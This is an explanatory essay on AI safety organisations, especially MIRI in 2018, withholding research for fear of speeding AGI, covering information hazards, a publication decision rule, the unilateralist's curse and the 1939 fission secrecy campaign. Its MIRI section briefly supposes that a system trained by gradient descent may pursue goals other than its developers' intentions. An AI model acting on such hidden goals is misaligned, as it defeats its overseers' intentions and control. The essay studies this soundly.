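# Withholding AI research by default for fear of speeding up AI capabilities

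## Information hazards and the habit of open publication in AI

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) usually publish what they find. Some AI safety organisations, which work to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, have instead withheld results for fear that publishing them would help others build dangerous AI sooner. The clearest case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them.

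The fear depends on a distinction between capabilities and alignment. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, such as write code, prove theorems or recognise faces. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Progress on one need not bring progress on the other. For example, a program could get much better at hacking without becoming any more likely to stop when told. People who withhold research mostly have artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. They think somebody may build AGI before anybody has solved alignment. On that view, a discovery that brings AGI closer without advancing alignment as much takes away time that alignment researchers need.

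Many of them also expect a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI within days to months, too quickly for outsiders to correct mistakes. Writers define the speeds differently. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts minutes, hours or days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. *AI takeoff*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, also includes months in "hard takeoff". A slow takeoff gives governments time to react and lets engineers test a series of systems, each somewhat stronger than the last, whereas in a fast one, events inside a single project may matter far more than the rest of the world's response.

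### How safety work spills over into capabilities

Safety research can make AI systems more capable as well as safer, and if it only made them safer, there would be little reason to hide it from AI developers. Such a gain in capability is a capability spillover, which *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide for machine-learning researchers, calls a "capabilities externality".

Training on human preferences is a clear example. To make a language model do what its users want, a team has people compare its answers, then uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The aim may be safety, since a model that follows human wishes sounds safer than one that ignores them. But people prefer summaries that get the point and code that runs, so the training makes the model more competent as well as more obliging. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*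 notes that "users prefer smarter models". Work on truthfulness can have the same effect, because greater accuracy makes a model more truthful and is also what a capabilities researcher would want. Honesty and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its record of being right) are safer targets in this respect.

Some safety work does little to advance general capabilities. Anomaly detection, which means making a model notice inputs unlike those it trained on, tends to improve as image classifiers become more accurate, but researchers have also found ways to improve it with little effect on accuracy. The guide therefore recommends that researchers measure how a new method affects both a safety goal and a proxy for general capabilities, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet or reward in Atari games. This is sensible advice for methods that can be run on a benchmark,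 but it helps much less with a new mathematical idea, which has no ImageNet score and whose uses may take years to appear.

Research that spills over into capabilities is not always harmful. A more intelligent system may avoid failures that a less intelligent one would not, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* treats the effect of greater capabilities on safety as mixed. The paper also urges safety researchers to leave work on general capabilities to others because it is "obviously not neglected", a point that also bears on secrecy. If thousands of people are already advancing capabilities, one small group's accidental contribution may hardly change when AGI arrives. The case for withholding is stronger when the group has an idea that the rest of the field would otherwise take a long time to find.

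### Information hazards

People who worry about publishing such an idea often call it an information hazard, or "infohazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines the term as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, although that can also cause harm.

Information can be dangerous even without details. Bostrom calls the genetic sequence of a lethal virus a data hazard, because the specifics themselves create the risk. With an idea hazard, a general idea is enough. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a competent team of physicists needs. Sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough to start others working on it. An AI laboratory that keeps its code private but announces that a certain technique worked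 has therefore revealed part of the secret, perhaps the more useful part. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to facts that are already public causes harm. Secrecy can create this hazard by accident, since a rival who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that there is something worth finding.

Bostrom's definition covers information that hurts the person who hears it. His examples include a football result that spoils the recorded match and a letter telling a dying mother that her son has been killed. The definition also covers information that doesn't harm the hearer, and may even help them, but endangers everybody else once enough people have it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wanted separate words for the two. In a post titled *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, he proposed keeping "infohazard" for things a person would rather not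 be told, and settled on "exfohazard" for things like the DNA sequence of smallpox, which he could read without harming his own mind but would prefer that nobody knew. One reader replied that people in biodefence already use "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense and might as well continue. The broad sense has largely survived, so when AI researchers speak of infohazards they often mean exfohazards.

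Another post, *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, gives insights into AI capabilities as its main example of an exfohazard. It also addresses the problem that alignment researchers disagree about what is dangerous. If everyone feels free to repeat whatever they personally consider harmless, truly dangerous information will get out, or people will stop confiding in anyone who thinks differently. The post proposes that a researcher who knows of a supposed exfohazard only because a worried colleague disclosed it should keep quiet, whatever the researcher's own opinion, until they come across it independently. That seems workable between two colleagues, but it leaves open how anyone should check the worried colleague's judgement. One commenter complained that some people think "everything under the sun is exfohazardous".

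Bostrom did not present his catalogue of harms as a case for secrecy, and it does not amount to one. He left aside how common the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He thought the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist. Someone who does want to reduce the risk can also do less of the dangerous research. He warned that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and he quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders for whom access to secrets is a source of status and power.

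### The norm of open publication

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, usually announce results by posting papers on arXiv, a website that is free to authors and readers. They often do so before peer review, and other teams may be building on the work long before a conference accepts it. When the publisher of *Nature* planned a machine-learning journal that readers would have to pay for, many in the field objected. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite that backlash and the growing number of conferences that had begun to demand code and data as signs of how strong the norm of open publication was.

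Open publication lets researchers build on one another's work and spreads the benefits widely, whereas restriction can concentrate control over AI in a few rich groups and countries. But openness was never complete. As Whittlestone and Ovadya point out, few teams always released a system that others could run, and many papers lacked the data, models or code needed for a straightforward replication. Teams usually withheld these for convenience or commercial reasons, and rarely because they thought release would be dangerous.

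*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence from the period of how ordinary researchers in the field would feel about holding work back. It surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, between 16 September and 13 October 2019. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. One question was whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethical implications of publishing. A majority (59%) agreed, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. Support was higher among respondents who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it higher priority.

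Review is much less restrictive than nondisclosure, however, and the same respondents strongly favored sharing. Zhang and colleagues showed each person three aspects of research, drawn at random from seven, and asked how openly researchers should share them. Of those asked about a high-level description of the methods, 84% said researchers must share it every time, the strongest answer available. Only 22% said the same about the trained model. The field's norms therefore left room for a team to publish its paper and withhold its model, but very little for a team to withhold even an outline of its work.

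These numbers call for some caution because five in six of the people contacted did not respond, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had somewhat lower citation records. The question about review also covered ethical implications in general, so respondents could have said yes whether they had deepfakes in mind or feared an early AGI.

### Degrees of disclosure

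Whittlestone and Ovadya distinguish the content, timing and distribution of a release, and a team can be open on one of these while restricting another.

The most open option is to post the paper, the code, the training data and the trained model for anyone to use. A team can also hold back some of that material and still publish a full account of the method. In a staged release, it publishes a system or result in steps and watches for harm between them, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. Sharing only with selected groups is more restrictive. Nate Soares (2018), writing as MIRI's executive director in *2018 Update*, mentioned other closed safety research groups as possible recipients of its findings. The most restrictive option is nondisclosure, where a result stays inside the organisation and outsiders may not know that it exists.

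Researchers ordinarily publish their results unless there is a reason not to. MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" policy reversed this, requiring someone to make the case for each release. The choice of default matters most for the many results that nobody has examined closely, which would be published under the ordinary norm but withheld under MIRI's policy.

### Three motives for secrecy

Organisations keep AI research secret for at least three reasons, and from outside they can look identical.

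One reason to withhold research is to prevent misuse. A laboratory might withhold a system that writes convincing propaganda because it expects propagandists to use it. In Bostrom's typology this is an enemy hazard, because the danger comes from people who mean harm. Delay can be quite effective against misuse. Computer-security researchers routinely hold back the details of a flaw until the affected company has repaired it, after which publication does much less damage.

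Another reason to withhold research is to protect a commercial lead. A company that spends heavily on a training method has an interest in keeping it from rivals, even if they aren't malicious. Bostrom classifies this as a competitiveness hazard. The company is usually happy for anyone to use the product, as long as the method stays secret.

The last motive, avoiding faster progress towards AGI, sets MIRI's policy apart from ordinary corporate secrecy. It corresponds most closely to what Bostrom calls a development hazard, where progress in a field creates new abilities that are dangerous no matter who holds them. The danger may come from a skilled, well-meaning engineer who reads a good idea and uses it to improve next year's model. No later patch can make the idea safe to publish. A product launch is compatible with the commercial motive but could be a mistake under this one, because it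 shows competitors what is possible.

Bostrom's discussion of military research suggests why even a group that trusts itself might hesitate to pursue some discoveries. Suppose a country is far ahead of its enemies, but secrecy can preserve a lead of only about one generation of weapons. If it rushes to invent the next bomb, it may gain no lasting lead and only expose everyone, including itself, to a more destructive kind of war sooner. An AI group that expects its discoveries to leak has a similar reason to be careful about what it discovers, as well as what it publishes.

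Sceptics of such restrictions argue that if people want a technology badly enough, another group will develop and release it anyway. Whittlestone and Ovadya take this point seriously but note that a delay can still help if it gives others time to build defences. This reasoning applies fairly straightforwardly to misuse. For AGI, the corresponding defence is progress on alignment, which secrecy may also slow because alignment researchers elsewhere cannot build on work they have never seen. Whether withholding research helps therefore depends on whether it delays capabilities more than alignment.

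A company that sincerely fears misuse can also profit from withholding its research, and outsiders who cannot inspect the research have little way of telling which motive led to the decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established processes and institutions to govern such decisions, partly so that laboratories could not use the danger of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

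### MIRI before 2017

MIRI's original goal, according to its own history, was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Within about three years he had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned most of its research to that. It was also public-facing for much of the following decade. It co-hosted the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on future technology, and Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI led to the creation of LessWrong.

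MIRI took its present name in 2013 and, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes it, made technical research its main business. Its "Agent Foundations" agenda, first published in 2014, was highly theoretical. One of its questions was how a reasoning system should think about a world that contains the system itself. In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, on machine learning, alongside the first. It was still publishing its results, but nervously. Before releasing logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, its researchers tried to make sure it was not dangerous. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, called their checking paranoid, given that the work involved "no practical engineering at all".

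## Why expecting a fast takeoff argues for withholding research

MIRI gave reasons of its own for its 2018 policy, but the general argument for withholding research doesn't depend on any one organisation. It has five premises:

1. If somebody builds AGI soon, before anybody has solved alignment, the result will probably be a catastrophe.
2. Only a few insights may separate present systems from AGI.
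3. Alignment research can supply such insights.
4. Nobody can take back a published result.
5. Withholding a result delays other developers by a useful amount.

### Objections to the premises

The value of delay depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Delay can reduce a 2% risk by at most two percentage points, but it could reduce a 60% risk by much more. Delay also achieves little unless someone uses the extra time to solve alignment and whoever eventually builds AGI adopts the solution, which a careless company might not do.

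The premise about insights is that AGI needs a handful of ideas that nobody has had yet. If so, a single paper could bring it years closer. On a rival view, progress comes mostly from computing power, and AGI arrives once developers have enough chips to train it. A paper then matters less, though a more efficient training method would still let developers do the same work with fewer chips. A researcher who takes this view should expect a typical idea to bring AGI days or weeks closer.

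Alignment research can also advance capabilities, though people disagree about how often it yields an important insight. Nate Soares argued in 2022 that unusual research is less likely than mainstream research to speed up AGI but could speed it up by a lot, whereas somebody else will probably come up with a mainstream idea within a few months or years anyway. He advised both kinds of researchers to be careful about what they publish.

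Because a group can publish a withheld result later but can't undo publication, anyone who expects to learn more about the danger has a reason to wait. However, some of the harm from waiting is irreversible too. If an alignment researcher elsewhere spends a year on a problem that the unpublished result would have solved, that year is lost even if the group publishes later.

Withholding achieves nothing if the people it is meant to delay would soon make the same discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this "counterfactual possession". They wrote mainly about deliberate misuse of AI, but suggest that their framework could also apply to unintended harm. They argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. A leading AI company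 is probably above that zone for routine improvements, because its own staff would find them. But even the best laboratories are in the zone for an idea that only a handful of people in the world could have had.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned this way, they would all publish, each believing that its own paper made no difference. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is good advice for groups that can influence one another, but it is less persuasive when a rival is certain to publish regardless.

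### What a fast takeoff adds

Someone could accept all five premises and still expect AI to improve gradually. In that case, publishing a dangerous result would be a mistake, but developers and governments would have some time to correct it. A fast takeoff would not give them that time. Alignment researchers would have to rely on whatever they understood when the takeoff began, and could not make up time they had lost before then.

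A fast takeoff also means that one careless group's system might be beyond anyone's control before a more careful group had finished building its own. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups know how to build AGI and that each independently has a 90% chance of taking adequate care. There is then a 65% chance that at least one doesn't, compared with 27% if only three groups know how. On this view, publishing an insight is dangerous partly because it increases the number of groups that know how to build AGI.

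Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects a slower takeoff, which he defines in *Arguments about fast takeoff* as the economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano thinks AI systems weaker than AGI will already have transformed the world by the time AGI arrives, so AGI would not surprise anyone.

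Gradual progress can still be quick. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which computing power drives progress and AI improves continuously. In this model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in only about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Four years is long enough to notice failures and fix some of them, but it is very short for alignment researchers, who are still looking for their field's basic concepts. A gradual takeoff therefore weakens the case for secrecy without removing it. It also makes results that shorten the takeoff more dangerous than results that only start it earlier, because alignment researchers could probably learn more from a month with near-AGI systems than from a month with much weaker ones.

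### A rule for deciding about one result

Someone who accepts the general argument still has to decide about particular results. A simple rule is to publish if other people's use of the result would remove more risk than the acceleration would add:

publish if B > m × r

Here B is how many percentage points the chance of catastrophe falls because other people use the result, m is how many months publication brings AGI forward, and r is how many percentage points of risk each lost month adds.

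The following numbers are invented. Suppose a group finds a way to make an AI system's plans easier for people to read, and the same method also makes the system better at planning. The group thinks that other alignment researchers could use the method to remove 0.3 points of risk, but that publishing it would bring AGI forward by two months, with each month adding 0.2 points. Publication would then add 0.4 points of risk and remove only 0.3, so the group should withhold the method. A change in any of these numbers can reverse the answer.

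| Invented case | Risk removed (B) | Months lost (m) | Risk per month (r) | Risk added (m × r) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Withhold |
| More alignment researchers can use the method | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Publish |
| Developers would soon find it themselves | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Publish |
| Takeoff is slow enough to correct some mistakes | 0.3 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Publish |
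| Takeoff is slow, but the method saves developers more time | 0.3 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Withhold |

The case of rediscovery assumes that developers would keep the method secret, so alignment researchers could learn it only from the group's paper. If the developers would publish it, the group's paper would do less good as well as less harm, and the decision might stay the same. People who say that a result will come out anyway often overlook the reduced benefit of publishing it.

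In the starting case, a 40% error in any one input could reverse the decision, and nobody can estimate these quantities that precisely. A group can therefore easily reach the answer it prefers, whether it wants credit for a paper or the status that comes with having a secret.

The rule also compares only publishing now with never publishing. Suppose that other people's use of the method would remove 0.5 points of risk, and that publication would bring AGI forward by either four months or not at all, with equal probability. Publishing now removes 0.5 points and adds 0.4 on average, a net reduction of 0.1. If the group could find out within a year whether publication would bring AGI forward, it could wait and publish only if it would not. That gives it an even chance of removing 0.5 points, or 0.25 on average. Waiting is better, even though publishing now would pass the rule, unless the delay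 destroys more than 60% of the benefit. This advantage depends on the group learning more about the method's effects during the year, because delay alone does nothing to improve the decision.

### Research that more people cannot speed up

Treating every lost month as equally harmful is a simplification. Soares's 2022 argument included a toy model in which losing a little time can be harmless or fatal, depending on when AGI arrives. He supposed that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so in principle 180 people could finish them in five years. He thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.

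The remaining 100 person-years of work consist of four pieces that each take 25 years. Four people could work on them at once, but a fifth wouldn't speed any of them up. Alignment therefore takes at least 25 years, however many researchers join.

If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. Suppose a project completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years. Nine-tenths of the research is then done, but AGI arrives after 24 years, a year before the four long pieces can be ready. Soares called losing those two years "a death sentence". He was answering researchers who defend their capabilities work by saying that it advances alignment even more. In his view, they are giving up scarce time in exchange for labour that is not the bottleneck.

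The two years matter only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If AGI is 40 years away, there is time to spare, and if it is 20 years away, alignment would have come too late anyway. Since nobody knows the date, the added risk from losing two years is the probability that AGI arrives in that window. Someone who thought AGI equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years would put this at 5%, or about 0.2 percentage points for each month lost, the figure in the starting case above.

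Soares thought that studying the behaviour of existing AI systems was mostly parallel work, because many people can make observations at once. He considered the search for the right theoretical concepts serial work. He wrote that fields of mathematics and science often develop around subtly bad concepts, until a generation that learned the old framework finds a better one. He therefore doubted that alignment would become easy once researchers had a nearly human-level system to study. Many more people would join the work, but he expected them to have only a few years.

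This history also counts against secrecy. A new generation cannot learn a framework, or find its flaws, unless somebody teaches it to them. In Soares's example, if secrecy stretched the long pieces of research from 25 years to 27, that would be just as fatal as bringing AGI forward by two years. Soares wanted a larger network of people to work on theory, provided they avoided publishing large advances that were especially likely to bring AGI closer.

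### The unilateralist's curse

When several groups hold the same result, any one of them can decide for all of them by publishing it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this leads to too much publication even if everyone wants only the common good. They compare it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

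In their model, each group estimates the value of an action and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the true value of publishing a result is −1, which means it would do harm, a single group has about a 16% chance of mistakenly judging it beneficial. If p is that chance and N groups judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 50% for four groups and 82% for ten. This can happen even if no group is selfish or reckless, because the group that most overestimates the value of publishing decides for everybody.

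A group that understands this should ask what to believe if it is the only one that wants to publish. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious it should be when the true value of acting is uncertain, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If there are two groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if its estimate is above 1. A majority vote is simpler and, in their model, does almost as well as knowing the true value. But groups doing secret research may be unable to hold a vote, because telling the others what they would be voting on could be the dangerous disclosure. The groups may not even know about each other, in which case each can try to imagine how a vote would go.

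The curse can also work in reverse. If everyone must agree before an action goes ahead, the most pessimistic person decides, and too little happens. So an organisation that gives each of several reviewers a veto over publication will tend to withhold too much.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour their advice, since much of what people now call progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Building on this admission, the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that loyalty, punishment and the desire to fit in already discourage people from acting alone, and that anyone who wants others to hold back should point to a specific harm. One reader replied that earlier inventors mostly changed when an invention arrived, whereas some inventions now could end human history. That is a good reason to treat AGI as a special case,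 but only if AGI would be catastrophic, which the unilateralist's curse does not show.

The curse is also somewhat in tension with the premise about delay. It is worst when many groups have the same result, which is when withholding by one group causes the least delay. If ten groups have a result, they can delay everyone else only if all ten withhold it.

### The attempt to keep nuclear fission secret

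In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to withhold research that might help Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. Katja Grace studied the episode for MIRI, looking for lessons about AI. According to MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), Grace concluded that Szilard caused scientists to withhold many sensitive results and probably slowed the German project "in expectation". She also concluded that this may not have mattered much, because the Germans ended up far behind the Americans for unrelated reasons. MIRI noted that nobody had separately vetted these conclusions.

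The historian Spencer Weart gives a fuller account in *Scientists with a secret*. Szilard had been thinking since 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which a neutron makes an atom release more neutrons, which then do the same to other atoms. When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris about the danger of bombs, and said that he might send a cable if American physicists agreed on any steps. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

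The average number of neutrons released by each fission was still secret. It was crucial because a chain reaction can sustain itself only if each fission causes at least one more on average. Fermi and Szilard's group estimated the number at about two, and agreed to delay its papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a competing group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and so did Niels Bohr, despite serious doubts.

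Joliot refused, partly because he disliked secrecy on principle. He also had practical reasons. As far as he knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and he found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to it. If others published first, his team might struggle to raise money for work on nuclear power. An inaccurate American press release had also made it seem that the main facts were already public. On 22 April, *Nature* published his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission.

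Weart traces official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to that paper. He judges that Szilard's plan came "within an inch of success" and then "failed disastrously". The episode resembles the unilateralist's curse, although Joliot was also thinking about money and who would get the credit. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the curse with a different example from the same year. They say that Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, triggered the British bomb project by confiding in colleagues after war broke out. In Weart's account, the French paper had already led the physicist George Thomson to start experiments and decide to warn the British government.

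Secrecy worked better in 1940. Szilard withheld a paper of his own on how to build a nuclear reactor. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which would show whether graphite, a form of carbon, could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding the figure, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked Fermi to keep it private. In May Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that suggested how to make plutonium. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process, without seeing its connection to fission. After protests from as far away as Britain, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them.

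The carbon measurement is the best-known evidence that this secrecy mattered. German physicists tested graphite in January 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

More recent work makes this less likely. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, find that the German graphite really was unsuitable. It contained more boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, than any graphite Fermi's team considered. A German physicist reported the boron within months of the test. In February 1942 a German army review acknowledged it, but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany also needed its scarce coke, the raw material for graphite, to make steel.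 American physicists got good enough graphite only after coming across an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42.

The secret number would hardly have surprised the Germans. Park and colleagues report that Werner Heisenberg had predicted the same value in 1939, and that the American measurement probably matched it only because of an experimental error. Publication might have encouraged German physicists to trust the prediction and look harder for impurities, but it would not have given them cleaner coke. Grace's cautious conclusion is therefore better supported than Weart's suggestion about the war. For Germany, materials seem to have mattered more than the missing idea, much as computing power may matter more than ideas in AI. But British, French and Soviet physicists also passed over carbon, and the number might have been more useful to them.

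The physicists also had advantages that AI researchers lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal editor's office. By June 1940 Germany was defeating France, and people who had opposed censorship changed their minds. AI researchers can post their own papers online, and no comparable emergency has united them.

In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian of nuclear secrecy credits Szilard's campaign with modest success. He thinks it mattered mainly because it got physicists to think about secrecy and created a system of review, which later became part of the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. The people who set up these controls expected them to be temporary, but many of the secrets became permanent. In 1945 some of the project's former scientists campaigned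 against keeping the field closed. They argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. That September, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told President Truman that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists.

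## MIRI's 2018 decision to keep most new research unpublished

### How MIRI handled secrecy before 2018

MIRI kept some of its research private long before the 2018 policy. Before 2013, it decided case by case what to publish. A staff member answering readers' questions wrote that many topics carried little risk and that Yudkowsky was preparing to discuss some of them in public. They also mentioned a meeting the following week about whether to publish one particular piece of research.

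When MIRI turned to technical research in 2013, it at first published more. According to its *2013 in Review*, MIRI produced roughly as much public-facing technical research that year as in all earlier years combined.

In a comment thread the same year, a reader assumed that MIRI thought a lot of its work was too dangerous to describe. Someone answering for MIRI, probably Yudkowsky, replied that it wasn't a lot and that, as far as the writer knew, no existing knowledge was imminently dangerous. The writer explained that withholding research was meant to give safety-minded projects a long-term advantage over other AGI projects. They could never build up that advantage if they shared every line of research until it became dangerous.

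Another reader doubted that this could work, arguing that people can't hide a large body of knowledge they are still developing the way they can hide a small, specific trade secret. The objection is serious because Fermi's colleagues in 1940 had only a single measurement to keep quiet about, whereas a research programme needs a stream of new people, who must learn what the others know and may later leave.

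Readers in the thread asked how much money it would take to get more of these articles. The answer was that $100,000 a year would probably pay for a full-time writer, if MIRI could find the right one, and that what kept MIRI from publishing was "almost never danger" but the difficulty of writing things up.

MIRI checked some results for danger, including logical induction, which it released in September 2016. In *Logical Induction*, a post on an investor's blog, Peter (2016) was pleased that the theory uses prediction markets. The theory treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a bet on it, and sets prices so that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. A company that trains neural networks would have no obvious use for this. MIRI had also worried about releasing timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of how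 to choose when someone else may be able to predict the choice. Anna Salamon, who called the checks paranoid, thought this was an even more extreme example.

Some outsiders took this caution as a sign that MIRI overrated its own results. When one of them raised the point in a discussion of a MIRI workshop, someone replied that a small result can still do a small amount of harm, and that anyone who ignores small harms should also ignore small benefits, and so would never do anything small. This is correct but leaves out the time researchers spend checking a result. For a small enough result, that time may be worth more than preventing whatever harm the check could catch.

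By the end of 2017, MIRI thought that an AGI project would need strong operational security and "research closure", the ability to keep its research to itself, in order to succeed. In an appeal for donations, MIRI (2017) wrote that such a project would also need trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good and a large enough lead over its rivals to spend time on safety. MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions. Meanwhile, it intended to share its own insights with leading AI developers, most of whom it was on good terms with.

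### The new rule and the research it covered

MIRI announced its policy on Thanksgiving Day, 22 November 2018. Several staff members wrote the announcement, which appeared under the name of Nate Soares, who endorsed it. Each decision to release a result would be "based usually on a specific anticipated safety upside". This is stricter than an ordinary safety review, which allows the release of any result that seems harmless, because someone would usually also have to say what good the release would do.

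The policy covered most of MIRI's research but mainly concerned a new programme based on ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. Fallenstein had begun its predecessor about three years earlier. MIRI wanted to find new foundations for optimisation, the process by which a computer searches for a good solution to a problem. These would be an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind modern machine learning. Gradient descent makes many small changes to the numbers inside a neural network, each of which slightly reduces the network's errors. It works very well, but nobody designs how the resulting network works, and it can be extremely hard to understand.

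Soares feared that a system built this way would pursue something other than what its developers had trained it to pursue. His example was evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control. MIRI hoped to develop methods that would be transparent from the start, make alignment easier, and apply as broadly as gradient descent, though not necessarily be as fast or as easy to use. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made very transparent without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had previously tried on a computer.

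The research involved a good deal of programming, much of it in Haskell, a language popular with people who like mathematical abstraction. MIRI had previously known how to use only a rather unusual kind of mathematician, but it now thought that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the work.

AI companies would obviously want a general replacement for gradient descent, so MIRI had better grounds for worrying about this programme than about logical induction. But the programme would have to succeed first. Soares called the research "blue sky" and said it would not be sorting pictures of cats anytime soon. MIRI abandoned the programme about two years later.

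The public learned the programme's aims, its main themes and the names of the people behind it, but none of the technical details. MIRI also continued its older research on agents that are part of the world they reason about, and had recently published a long introduction to that subject, *Embedded Agency*. A year later, MIRI (2019) still listed several new publications, including a decision-theory paper accepted by *The Journal of Philosophy*, but acknowledged that most of its work was not public-facing.

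### Time, focus and half-formed ideas

Several of MIRI's reasons had nothing to do with the danger of publishing. MIRI thought AGI was likely to cause a catastrophe. Its staff were quite uncertain about when AGI would arrive, but many found the recent pace of progress in machine learning alarming. They were in a hurry, and explaining research to outsiders took time they could spend doing more research. During this period, Soares came across a solution to the original version of one of MIRI's own open problems. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", because he was no longer putting much time into papers.

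MIRI also doubted that outsiders would gain much from reading its work. It described its research as "deconfusion", meaning making it possible to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares gave the example of infinity, which confused him when he was ten. He was puzzled that infinity plus eight is still infinity, and asked what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Although he was a worse mathematician than they were, he could think about infinity clearly by the age of twenty because he had learned better concepts that others had developed since then.

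Deconfusion can therefore spread very easily once somebody has finished it, but Soares thought it hardly spreads at all before then. Michael Faraday discovered a great deal about electricity and magnetism but could pass on his intuitions only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell read them and put the substance into a few equations. Soares thought MIRI's research at the time was at best like Faraday's notes, and he saw no reason to press it on people who could wait for the equivalent of Maxwell's equations. He often met readers of MIRI's papers who had badly misunderstood what the research was for, and concluded that they weren't getting much out of it.

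The comparison also suggests a difficulty for MIRI, because Maxwell worked out his equations by reading Faraday's notes, which he could not have done if Faraday had kept them private. The person who can finish a theory may work at a different institution, even if most other scientists can wait for the result. Soares acknowledged that a few researchers elsewhere cared about the same problems and that losing collaboration with them was a real drawback. He invited them to get in touch or consider joining MIRI.

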